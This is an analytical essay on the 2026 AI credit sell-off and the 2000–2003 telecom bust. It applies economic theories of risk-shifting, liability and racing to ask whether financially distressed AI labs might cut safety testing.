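The sell-off reached the weakest borrowers first. CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%. By the week ending 16 October, they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average risky corporate bond yielded 8.41% that week, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), so general credit conditions explain only a little of the rise in CoreWeave's yield. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports that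 CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% in one day.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its signed orders more than covered its debts. It had more than $100 billion of orders against $51 billion of debt and other obligations, and about two-thirds of the orders came from companies with good credit ratings. But CoreWeave has to buy chips before it can fill the orders, and analysts expect it to spend about $50 billion a year. OpenAI's $22 billion of contracts probably make up a good part of the remaining third. One of CoreWeave's loans also runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*).

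A higher yield on CoreWeave's existing bonds raises its costs only when it borrows again, because the interest on those bonds is fixed. Borrowing another $10 billion at 16% instead of 9.675% would cost an extra $630 million a year, about as much as CoreWeave lost in the second quarter.

Schmedders reports that by late October the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of its $18 billion holding in Meta's Hyperion debt and half of a $10 billion holding in debt for an Oracle data center. Other investors were still buying, and AI-related borrowers sold $67 billion of bonds in five issues between 29 October and 6 November. Technology shares dropped on 5 November, and the yield on one CoreWeave bond passed 16% at about the same time.

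By mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion in market value since June. That is 30% to 42% of the loss Hepp assumed, though the two figures may not cover the same companies.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $93.5 billion after the underwriters exercised an option to buy extra shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The extra shares brought in about $12 billion of that. In the earlier example where Anthropic's revenue levels off, this would fund the company for about another two months.

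Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their $83 offer price that day, while the S&P 500 fell 2% and CoreWeave fell more than 6%, according to a CNBC report that Ya Libnan reposted. On 20 November, Anthropic's shares fell about 10%, to $87.28. Nvidia fell about 6%, and the chipmakers AMD and Marvell each fell more than 8%.

Anthropic would have raised about $47 billion even if the same shares had sold for half the price. The fall on the second day did not reduce the amount it raised, because the buyers had already paid.

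The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 25 November, according to Prior's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (2026). AI shares then rallied at the end of the month. Reports on 1 December, including dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), put Anthropic's value at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, close to its value when it listed.

The rally did not end concerns in the bond market. Schmedders noted on 3 December that when the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for two separate vehicles that had borrowed for Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas. Both projects depended on Meta as their tenant, although they were formally different investments.

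### What default insurance says about the chance of failure

The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the insured debt per year. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt would have cost about $1.3 million a year. The headline figure of a 68% chance of default comes from converting such a price into a probability.

Let s be the yearly price per dollar insured, λ the borrower's default intensity, and R the share of the debt that lenders recover after a default. The insurer pays out 1 − R if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even when

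s = λ(1 − R), which gives λ = s/(1 − R).

The chance of default within five years is then 1 − e^(−5λ). Traders usually assume R is 40%, so at 1,314 points λ is 0.1314/0.6, or about 22% a year, and the five-year chance is 67%. If lenders would recover 20%, the five-year chance at the same price is 56%.

The same calculation for three companies in early November gives these results:

| Company | Price of insurance | Implied chance of default in five years |
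|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,100 points | 60% |
| Oracle | 298 points | 22% |
| Nvidia | 139 points | 11% |

Hardly anyone thinks Nvidia's chance of defaulting by 2031 is as high as the one in nine implied by the price of default insurance. Sellers of this insurance want extra pay for covering losses that would arrive when everything else they own is falling too, so the implied chances are too high, and probably by more in a panic. Another reason for caution is that in Giesecke and colleagues' long record of American bonds, the extra interest that investors demanded didn't help predict defaults.

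The ranking is more believable than the levels. Investors thought CoreWeave far more likely to fail than Oracle, and Oracle more likely to fail than Nvidia. The price of insurance against an Nvidia default had risen 76% in a month, from about 79 points, but Nvidia was still a much safer borrower than CoreWeave had been in June.

Oracle's finances could worsen suddenly. Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that a downgrade of Oracle could force them to sell its bonds. Oracle would then find it harder to borrow for the data centers it has promised to OpenAI.

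### Which labs could still raise money

Share prices fell together across chip makers, hyperscalers, neoclouds and Anthropic, but some companies could still raise money more easily than others. CoreWeave faced yields that few businesses could afford, while large companies sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds and Anthropic completed the biggest share sale on record. Many smaller AI companies postponed their listings until 2027.

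OpenAI did less well than Anthropic. In February 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that it had raised $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank. By March the total was $122 billion. In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, presumably as part of the same effort (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). On 1 December it was still trying to complete a round of up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. It had also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

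Investors seem to be disputing OpenAI's price more than refusing to fund it. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and still only 3.3% at $600 billion. Investors objected that OpenAI and Anthropic should not be worth similar amounts, since OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the latest quarter and Anthropic lost $567 million. They may well buy at a lower price, but OpenAI may be slow to accept one because it has told its staff and partners it is worth over $1 trillion.

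The expected investors include SoftBank, the Emirati fund MGX and several venture capital firms. Exame doesn't name Amazon or Nvidia among them, but its list isn't complete. If OpenAI's suppliers are investing less, it depends more on investors who don't profit from selling it chips and would therefore have less reason to rescue it in a bust.

OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no rating from a major agency, which may raise its interest costs. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, but still expects to use up $40 billion of cash that year.

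Anthropic's success may be partly due to timing. The ECB estimates that American listings were on course to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025. SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised $179 billion. The ECB notes that waves of listings have often come near the top of the market, so a record share sale in November is consistent with a bust in 2027. Anthropic would, however, enter that bust having already raised its money.

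### Why the autumn is a poor experiment

Several things went wrong at once, with different implications for the labs. An espionage scandal and leadership turmoil at Nvidia hurt the company but did not suggest that customers wanted less AI. Fears of stricter export controls hurt companies that sell chips to Asia, but such controls could help American labs by leaving more chips for them. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic cut into both labs' income. The investor Dan Niles told CNBC that their combined revenue growth slowed from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, while their combined losses grew.

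Another pressure came from local bans on construction, which Goldman Sachs estimated could affect 45% of planned American data center capacity. Central banks were also raising interest rates after an energy shock, as the ECB describes, which made borrowing more expensive.

The pattern of price falls doesn't distinguish between these causes. On 20 November, chip makers fell far more than Amazon and Microsoft, which each lost less than 1%. Trouble over Nvidia and export controls could explain that, but so could a fear that hyperscalers will soon buy fewer chips, which would hit chip makers first.

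The episode was also too short to be an AI investment bust. OpenAI and Anthropic each went into it with more than $100 billion, so two months of falling prices could not have exhausted either company's funds. Both would have been expected to survive until December even if a long bust would ruin several labs, so their survival is not evidence either way about whether it would.

Press reports on the two companies' finances up to 3 December describe losses, a delayed listing and a lower valuation, but no missed payment. CoreWeave's bonds lost value because investors feared a default, though the orders it relied on were still in place. OpenAI's listing, planned for the first half of 2027, will be a harder test if AI shares are still weak then, because the company will have been spending cash for several more months and will have to publish its accounts.

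## What the telecom bust shows

The American telecommunications bust of 2000 to 2003 is probably the closest precedent for an AI investment bust. Unlike the autumn 2026 sell-off, it lasted long enough to show what a long loss of funding does to an industry. Like the railroads of the 1870s, telecom carriers borrowed heavily to build networks before they had the customers to pay for them. Their suppliers lent them part of the money.

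### How the carriers overbuilt

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, and new carriers rushed in. According to Channel Futures' *Identity Crisis*, AT&T, Sprint, MCI and WorldCom had laid nearly three-quarters of the country's long-distance fiber by the end of 1996, but their share fell to 30% over the next three years.

Rob Gensler, a fund manager, described the money behind this at the *En Banc Hearing* (2002) of the FCC, the American telecom regulator. Carriers had traditionally spent about 20% of their revenue on new equipment and networks, but at the peak they spent almost twice that share. Funds that buy high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, were putting over 30% of their new money into telecom. The high-yield market grew from $271 billion in mid-1996 to $597 billion in mid-2000. If telecom had taken 30% of that growth throughout, it would have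 raised about $100 billion from high-yield bonds, on top of bank loans, safer bonds and shares. By some estimates, the industry owed nearly $1 trillion by 2002.

Deseret News reported that companies laid 100 million miles of fiber around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion, but only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active in June 2001. *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future* (Gabriel, 2002), written for the agency that insures American bank deposits, questioned whether this was a glut. Laying cable made up only about 5% of the cost of a working line, so it made sense to bury extra fiber while the trench was open. The unused share therefore overstates how much money the carriers wasted. It also understates their spare capacity, because new equipment had raised the number of channels each fiber could carry from eight to nearly 160 by the end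 of 2000.

Demand grew much less than the carriers had expected, and many of the newcomers couldn't pay the interest on their debts, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. They stopped buying equipment. Monthly orders fell from $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001, according to Gabriel.

### Who failed, and when

Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, tracked defaults on high-yield bonds in the United States and Canada:

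| Year | Communications companies that defaulted | Defaulted bonds, all industries | Price of telecom bonds just after default, per $100 owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11 | $23.5 billion | $26 |
| 2000 | 8 | $30.3 billion | $25 |
| 2001 | 39 | $63.6 billion | $16 |
| 2002 | 26 | $96.9 billion | $17 |

Telecom accounted for more than half of the defaulted debt in both 2001 and 2002, about $85 billion in total. Moody's, using a different sample, put telecom's share for 2001 at 26%. The prices in the last column are what creditors could get by selling immediately, which may differ from what they eventually recovered. Across all industries, the price in a typical year was about $39.

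In Europe, 40% of high-yield corporate bonds by value defaulted in 2002 alone, and telecom companies owed well over 90% of that debt. The five-lab example assumed that each lab has a 50% chance of failing in a bust. That looked high compared with the railroad record, but it looks less extreme compared with the telecom record, at least for a company with as much debt as those telecom companies had.

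The smaller and newer companies failed first. Iridium, a satellite phone company, went bankrupt in August 1999, according to a list in the Los Angeles Times (2002). PSINet, Winstar and 360networks followed between March and June 2001, and Exodus, which ran data centers, went bankrupt that September. All five had less than $6 billion in assets. Global Crossing, which had $22.4 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

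WorldCom defaulted in July 2002 on about $30 billion of bonds, two months after losing its investment-grade rating. Altman and Bana thought its finances had long looked weak, but not like those of a company about to fail. They believed it went bankrupt because lenders stopped trusting it and it couldn't refinance its debts. A lab that depends on regular refinancing could fail just as suddenly, even if it were large and well known.

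PSINet went bankrupt nine months after equipment orders peaked, and WorldCom defaulted 25 months after they peaked. So the slow crisis Hepp expects in AI would have a precedent.

The old local telephone companies survived. They had near-monopolies in their areas and customers who paid every month. Their profits fell too, and they cut jobs and investment, but Gabriel correctly expected them to outlast the newcomers. One of them, Verizon, later bought what was left of WorldCom. Datamation reports that Asian investors bought Global Crossing's network.

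Google and Meta resemble those telephone companies more than they resemble Global Crossing. But a company can survive a bust and still cut its investment. Gensler told the FCC that investors, including him, were "demanding, almost imploring" managers to hand money back instead of spending it. Shareholders could similarly press a profitable parent company to shrink its AI unit.

### What suppliers lost by lending to customers

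Nortel, Alcatel, Lucent and Siemens had all lent large sums to the carriers that bought their equipment, according to Euromoney's *Vendor finance*. Tech Monitor reported that Lucent was the most aggressive lender. InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* put the total credit Lucent extended at $8.1 billion. That was slightly more than Lucent's quarterly sales before the slump.

Winstar, a wireless carrier, shows how such an arrangement could end. Lucent had extended it $2 billion in financing and Cisco $500 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Over about ten days, Lucent gave Winstar several payment extensions. Winstar then missed about $75 million in interest, filed for bankruptcy, and sued Lucent for $10 billion, accusing it of breaking a five-year supply agreement (Gregson 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*).

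This suggests that struggling companies can't rely on their suppliers' patience. Winstar had received about a quarter of all the credit Lucent extended, so Lucent had a strong reason to keep it alive, and the missed interest was small by comparison. But Lucent was also under financial strain. AI suppliers such as Google and Nvidia have far more cash than Lucent did, so their patience should last longer, unless the same bust also cuts their income.

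The bust left Lucent with billions of dollars in unpaid customer bills. It lost $8.8 billion in a single quarter of 2001, much more than it lost on loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Reports $8.8-Billion Loss*. Most of the quarter's loss came from restructuring, including severance pay and writing off obsolete stock and equipment. Its sales had fallen 28% from a year earlier. Nortel lost $19.4 billion in one quarter that year, also mostly for reasons other than bad loans. A supplier that lends to its customers loses both the loans and the future sales when they fail.

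IT World Canada's *Telecom equipment giants rethink the value of vendor financing model* describes how both companies then lent less. This removed a source of money for the carriers still operating. Broadcom, whose guarantees on Anthropic's chips could reach nine times Lucent's total credit, might react the same way.

### How managers behaved as the money ran out

WorldCom paid other carriers to use their lines, an everyday cost that a company should subtract from its profit immediately. In June 2002, WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of such costs as investments, which reduce profit a little at a time over many years. For example, a company that pays $1 billion for lines and spreads the cost over ten years reports $900 million more profit in the first year than it should. The trick can hide a cash shortage from lenders but can't prevent one, because the company has still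 paid out the full $1 billion.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused WorldCom of doing this starting in early 2001, when growth was slowing but lenders still trusted the company, and more than a year before it lost its investment-grade rating. If financial pressure makes labs cut corners, they may likewise start while they are still trying to protect a high valuation, long before they look distressed.

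Other carriers inflated their revenue by swapping capacity. Suppose two carriers sell each other $100 million of capacity. Each records its sale as revenue immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years. Each then reports a $95 million profit for the first year, although neither has gained any money. Government Technology reported that in 2002 the SEC was investigating Qwest's swaps and the Justice Department was investigating the company. Qwest paid $250 million in 2004 to settle the SEC's fraud charges, without admitting or denying them.

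The swaps also made the industry look more overbuilt than it was. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that too many carriers entered the market if one includes the network miles they swapped or leased, but not if one counts only the networks they built. AI has a similar double-counting problem, since the same computing power can appear in a lab's commitments, a cloud company's orders and a chip maker's forecasts.

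Equipment makers had accounting trouble as well. Nortel fired its chief executive, finance chief and controller in 2004, after announcing that it had overstated earlier losses by more than $900 million, according to RCR Wireless. Overstating losses can make later profits look better.

All of this deceived investors, but it doesn't show that struggling carriers made their services less safe. A carrier that neglected its backup systems or emergency calls to save money would be better evidence of that. The FCC's chairman worried about keeping services running through the bankruptcies, but that isn't evidence that standards fell.

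Not every company that failed had committed fraud, either. In 2002, 26 communications companies defaulted, and Altman and Bana link three of that year's large bankruptcies (WorldCom, Global Crossing and the cable company Adelphia) to alleged fraud. Investigators also look hardest at companies that have collapsed, so the record probably exaggerates the connection between financial distress and fraud.

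Still, WorldCom's managers risked prison to keep money coming in, which suggests that the threat of punishment may not be enough to restrain a lab's managers either. A lab that hid a failed safety test could similarly bring in money by releasing a new model sooner. It is much less clear whether managers could justify that to themselves as easily as moving a cost from one column to another.

### How AI differs from telecom

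| | Telecom at the bust | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the main asset | Decades for fiber, less for the equipment attached to it | Perhaps five years for chips |
| Main customers | Many businesses and households | A few labs rent much of the capacity |
| Largest backers | Many with little or no spare cash | Profitable, though most spend more cash than they bring in |
| Funding | Heavy debt at the new carriers | Mostly shares at the labs, heavy debt at neoclouds |
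| Demand | Growing, with falling prices | Growing, with some labs short of computing power |

Chips lose their value faster than fiber, which makes an AI bust worse for creditors. If demand arrives five years late, a fiber cable still has most of its life left, but a chip may be nearly worthless. A glut of chips should also end sooner than a glut of fiber. In 2002, analysts expected the excess transatlantic capacity to last five years or more, whereas most of today's chips will be obsolete five years from now.

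AI suppliers are more fragile than the carriers were because they have only a few large customers. Oracle could suffer enormous damage if OpenAI left, while a telephone company could survive the loss of any single household or business.

The cash flow of the largest backers is the best reason to expect a milder outcome. Through 2025, American companies were paying for the AI build-out mostly from their profits, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*. By late 2026 they relied less on profits, but Alphabet and Microsoft, unlike Global Crossing, could still cut their investment and survive on their existing businesses.

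How the debt compares depends on whether AI companies are set against the dot-coms, the internet start-ups of the time, or the telecom carriers. The Economic Policy Institute says the investment behind the 2001 crash was financed mostly with shares, so shareholders lost their money and little else happened. That fits the dot-coms but not the carriers, which defaulted on tens of billions of dollars of bonds. Basis Point Insight's *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* makes the same exception for telecom. In their funding, labs look more like the dot-coms and neoclouds more like the carriers. But a lab with long computing contracts can't shrink as easily as a dot-com could.

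Demand also looks better for AI, since Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026, while the carriers had fiber they couldn't use. But growing use didn't save the carriers, because they couldn't stop prices from falling. If customers use 15% more of a service and its price drops by 20%, the seller's revenue falls by 8%. A long price war between OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce their revenue in the same way.

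### Whether AI is closer to the dot-coms or to 2008

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks AI resembles the dot-com boom more than the housing bubble that ended in 2008. Harikrishnan A (2025), in *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*, reports three reasons: the dot-com bust led to only a shallow recession, technology shares are a smaller part of household wealth than housing was, and he sees nothing in AI like the bank runs of 2008. If AI companies go bankrupt, he said, "they're not banks". Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues but opposes rescuing it.

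The Economic Policy Institute's estimates support him. If share prices fell back to near their usual ratio to profits, households could lose about $10 trillion. People spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose in shares, so spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of national income. A dollar lost on housing cuts spending by at least twice as much as a dollar lost in shares.

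*After the AI Crash* (2026) argues instead that a crash could look more like 2008, because the economy relies too heavily on AI investment and much of the financing is opaque. That opacity could hide losses from the tests that Hepp and the ECB ran. But both found that lenders' direct losses would be manageable, so Furman seems more likely to be right about the banks.

But the telecom bust happened in the same shallow recession that Furman finds reassuring. The American economy still grew by 0.3% in 2001, the FCC's chief economist told the hearing, yet 65 communications companies defaulted in that year and the next. Telecom companies also cut about half a million jobs and lost $2 trillion in market value. So an AI bust could ruin several labs without a banking crisis or even a deep recession.

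Those 65 defaults came from the same boom and were exposed to the same recession, so they count as one case for estimating how often a technology bust ruins the leading companies. People also remember this case because it ended so badly, and they would be less likely to compare AI to a boom that faded without mass defaults. The telecom bust shows that an industry can fail this way while its customers keep using more of its product, but we can't use it to estimate how likely OpenAI and Anthropic are to do the same.

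## Theories of risk-taking near ruin

WorldCom's managers broke the law to keep money coming in, but one industry's collapse can't show whether financial trouble generally makes companies reckless. Economists have theories about when it should, most of them developed for ordinary borrowers and banks. How well these theories fit an AI lab therefore depends on who funds the lab and what its managers would lose if it failed.

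### Why owners may prefer a bad gamble

Jensen and Meckling (1976) explain why the owners of an indebted company may choose a project that lowers its total value. Economists call this risk-shifting. Owners get whatever remains after the company pays its creditors, and they can't lose more than they put in. They therefore keep most of the gains from a risky project, while creditors bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

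Suppose a lab is worth $50 billion and owes $100 billion. It can play safe, or it can rush out a new model and hope to win back the market:

| Billions of dollars | Play safe | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lab | 50 | 180 | 5 | 40 |
| Owners get | 0 | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Creditors get | 50 | 100 | 5 | 24 |

On average, the gamble destroys $10 billion of value, but the owners gain $16 billion because the creditors lose $26 billion. Economists call such a bet "gambling for resurrection" when the company will fail unless a long shot succeeds.

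Owners can be tempted to gamble before the company is insolvent. If the same lab were worth $110 billion, playing safe would leave its owners with $10 billion, less than the $16 billion they could expect from the gamble. They would prefer to play safe only if the lab were worth more than $116 billion.

Lenders who expect owners to take desperate gambles near ruin will charge more or lend less, which gives owners a reason to promise restraint when they borrow. A bust can weaken this safeguard, because someone who lent to the lab when it was worth $500 billion had little reason to worry about such gambles and can't raise the interest rate on a fixed-rate loan afterwards.

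Debt can also make owners spend too little on protecting the company. Jensen and Meckling cite an argument by the economist Stewart Myers that an indebted firm may turn down a profitable project because only its creditors would benefit. Safety work can be that kind of project. If spending $2 billion on security would prevent losses averaging $10 billion at the lab worth $50 billion, the creditors would get the whole benefit, so the owners would refuse to put up the money.

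These theories concern financial risk, not danger to the public. A failing lab could bet everything on a cheaper training method and harm only its investors. Risk-shifting makes AI less safe only if the gambles available to the lab are unsafe, such as releasing a powerful model before its testers have finished.

### Harm that the lab can't pay for

Suppose the rushed model also has a 2% chance of doing $500 billion of harm to outsiders, or $10 billion on average. This raises the gamble's expected cost to society from $10 billion to $20 billion. Neither the owners nor the creditors have reason to count the extra cost, except for any part a court could make the lab pay.

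Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when a company can't pay for the harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 has as much to fear from a $30,000 judgment as from a $100,000 one. In his model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, ℓ is the harm it would do, and y is the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes

x + p(x)·ℓ,

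but a company that cares only about its average costs, and must pay for every accident it causes, minimizes

x + p(x)·y.

If a company's assets are less than the loss an accident would cause, the company takes too little care. Shavell proves that its care falls as its assets fall and reaches zero if they are low enough.

Suppose a testing program costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 4% to 1%. It prevents $3 billion of harm on average, so it is worth running. A lab with $100 billion to lose would run it. A lab with only $20 billion to lose would skip it, because the tests would save the lab just $600 million in expected payments. The tests save a lab more than they cost only if it has more than about $33 billion to lose.

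That example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If running the tests counts as reasonable care, they remove the lab's entire 4% risk of having to pay, and the dividing line drops to $25 billion. Shavell therefore concludes that the problem is milder under negligence, although in Shavell's model a poor enough company takes too little care under both rules. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the problem is worse under negligence when care costs money, as safety testing does.

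Compulsory insurance might help. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that premiums would make frontier AI developers pay for expected losses in advance. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. But Shavell shows that full insurance makes matters worse if insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because a fully insured company has nothing to lose from an accident. An insurer could easily check that a lab had hired guards, but would find it much harder to check that the lab had tested a model properly.

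### Whether the theory fits labs funded by shareholders

With no debt, the owners in the example would get $50 billion by playing it safe and $40 billion on average by gambling, so they would refuse the gamble. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from shareholders, so the simplest form of risk-shifting fits them poorly. But many of Anthropic's long-term commitments are take-or-pay contracts, which, like debt, require it to pay a fixed amount even if it doesn't use what it agreed to buy.

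A long-term contract for computing power acts like debt when the lab can't cancel it and the computing power is worth less than the lab must pay. Suppose a lab has promised $10 billion a year for five more years. If it can use the capacity profitably, or rent it out for $10 billion a year, the contract is no burden. If customers leave and the capacity would rent for only $4 billion a year, the contract is equivalent to a debt of $6 billion a year, or $30 billion in total. A lab that never took out a loan can therefore become, in effect, heavily indebted in a bust, when its revenue is also falling.

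Anthropic's SpaceX contracts, which it will soon be able to cancel at short notice, are less like debt than its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Those three suppliers are also shareholders, so they would get part of the gains from a gamble. If the creditors in the example owned half of the lab's shares, the gamble would give them $32 billion on average instead of $24 billion, but they would still prefer the $50 billion they would get if the lab played safe.

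The judgment-proof problem can arise even when a lab has no debt. An accident can wipe out the value of the lab's shares, but after a 90% fall in the share price, the owners have only a tenth as much to lose. Skipping tests would still save as much money as before, say $1 billion, so the risk becomes more attractive to them.

### What founders, staff and directors stand to lose

Managers may refuse risks that owners would welcome. Jensen and Meckling note that managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have reason to avoid one, even at the owners' expense. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, similarly argue that managers' caution may offset the excessive risk-taking that deposit insurance encourages in bank owners. Managers have this reason for caution as long as it is likely to save their jobs, which is no longer the case for a chief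 executive whose company will run out of money in six months unless something changes.

A lab's employees own shares too, and after a crash these may be worth little unless a risky bet succeeds. But good engineers can usually find another job, while founders can't replace their company as easily. Engineers would also rather not start a new job known for their part in a disaster.

Anthropic's board has different incentives because a trust generally elects most of its directors. The trust's members would get none of the $16 billion that tempts the owners in the example, but they might still approve the gamble if they believe that Anthropic's survival makes AI safer because its rivals are less careful. Suppose the gamble raises the chance of survival from zero to 20% and adds a 2% chance of a catastrophe. A director who thinks that losing the company would be more than a tenth as bad as the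 catastrophe should vote for it. A mission-bound board therefore protects against greed, but it could still take a bad gamble if it overestimates the company's importance.

### Reasons for a weak lab to stay careful

A company that expects future profits has something to lose by failing. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines franchise value as what a firm's expected future profits are worth today, provided it stays in business. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) uses this idea to explain why major problems appeared only in the early 1980s, although deposit insurance had encouraged American banks to take risks for about fifty years. Keeley argues that growing competition had reduced the value of a bank's business, so banks had less to lose and took more risk. A long price war between OpenAI and Anthropic could have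 the same effect on them.

A fall in a developer's share price wouldn't necessarily push its managers to take more risks, because they may think the market is wrong. A founder who still expects AI to earn trillions has a lot to lose, whatever the current share price.

But franchise value encourages caution only if caution is likely to preserve it. Suppose a cautious lab has a 95% chance of surviving the year, and rushing out a model would raise that to 97% but add a 5% chance of an accident that ruins the company. Rushing would lower its chance of survival to about 92%, so a lab with a valuable future would wait. Now suppose the lab is short of cash and has a 50% chance of surviving if it is cautious and, before counting accidents, 70% if it rushes. With the same accident risk, rushing still raises its chance to about 67%, and the more valuable its future, the stronger its reason to rush.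 The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* describes a similar limit for banks, whose franchise value may not protect them if depositors run.

Reputation should also restrain a lab, because customers who discover that it has cut corners may leave. This threat is weaker if the lab expects to go bankrupt before they find out. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable. Debt can have the opposite effect when the firm's assets would sell for a lot if it closed. One possible reason is that the owners of a debt-free firm could cheat customers, close the firm and keep the money from selling its assets, whereas an indebted firm's creditors would take that money. Labs rent many of their chips and would have less to sell, so the first result seems more relevant to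 them.

Customers may pay more for safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that bear some of the cost when the AI they use goes wrong, which lets a developer charge more for a safer product. Even a struggling lab then has a commercial reason to prevent errors that hurt its customers. This incentive does little to prevent harm to everyone else, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares to pollution. For example, a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers won't pay extra to stop a foreign government from stealing the model.

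Lenders would want to prevent the gamble in the example, since it costs them $26 billion. Loan agreements often restrict dividends and further borrowing, but Jensen and Meckling point out that an agreement covering every risky decision would practically require the lenders to run the company. Lenders also care more about repayment than safety, so they might well block an expensive training run but not an early release that brings in cash.

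Some loan terms reward haste. Anthropic could owe up to $1.7 billion a year in extra interest if it misses the revenue conditions on its Broadcom loan. Short-term loans might work better. *Product Market Efficiency* argues that they discourage hidden cuts in quality, because outside investors capture most of the gain from those cuts. But a lab that has to keep renewing its loans is also more likely to run out of cash.

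Running out of money makes a lab safer mainly at the very end, when unpaid suppliers cut off its computing power and it can no longer train a dangerous new model. Until then, it could keep training on the capacity it had already promised to buy. It could also do harm without training anything, for example by releasing a model it had held back.

### Racing against weakened rivals

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

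Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower (1 − e)s on average. It will therefore try to overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without provoking a challenge, so it chooses that level, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. When e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 60% if its lead (Δ) is 0.3, and 20% if its lead is 0.1.

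If a bust slows both teams equally, the lead stays the same and so does safety. If it mainly hurts the follower, the leader can be more careful, but if it mainly hurts the leader, the race gets closer and more dangerous. A bust can also raise e, because losing might now mean bankruptcy instead of second place. If e rises from 0.5 to 1 while the lead stays at 0.3, the safety level falls from 60% to 30%.

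The teams in this model never run out of money, and the race has only one winner. Real labs release AI systems repeatedly and share the market, so a lab with plenty of cash can lose one round and try again. The model is therefore more relevant to labs that expect their next release to decide whether they survive.

Theories of ordinary competition also disagree about how debt affects firms' behavior. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) cites an argument by Brander and Lewis that debt can commit competing firms to produce aggressively, because owners who lose everything in bad times anyway will favor expansion that pays off only in good times. But *Pricing Strategy and Financial Policy* (1998) reports that prices usually rose after a major company in an industry was bought with borrowed money. The notable exceptions were cases where the company's rivals had little debt, and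 the paper's model explains how high debt can leave a firm vulnerable to predatory pricing. If OpenAI and Anthropic were both short of money, they might ease their price war, but Google could keep prices low and leave both under pressure to release new models quickly.

### What AI safety writers expect from a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post written when OpenAI was raising money at a $300 billion valuation, argues that a crash would make labs easier to restrain because executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and public anger would make strict rules possible. It urges campaigners to prepare for a crash.

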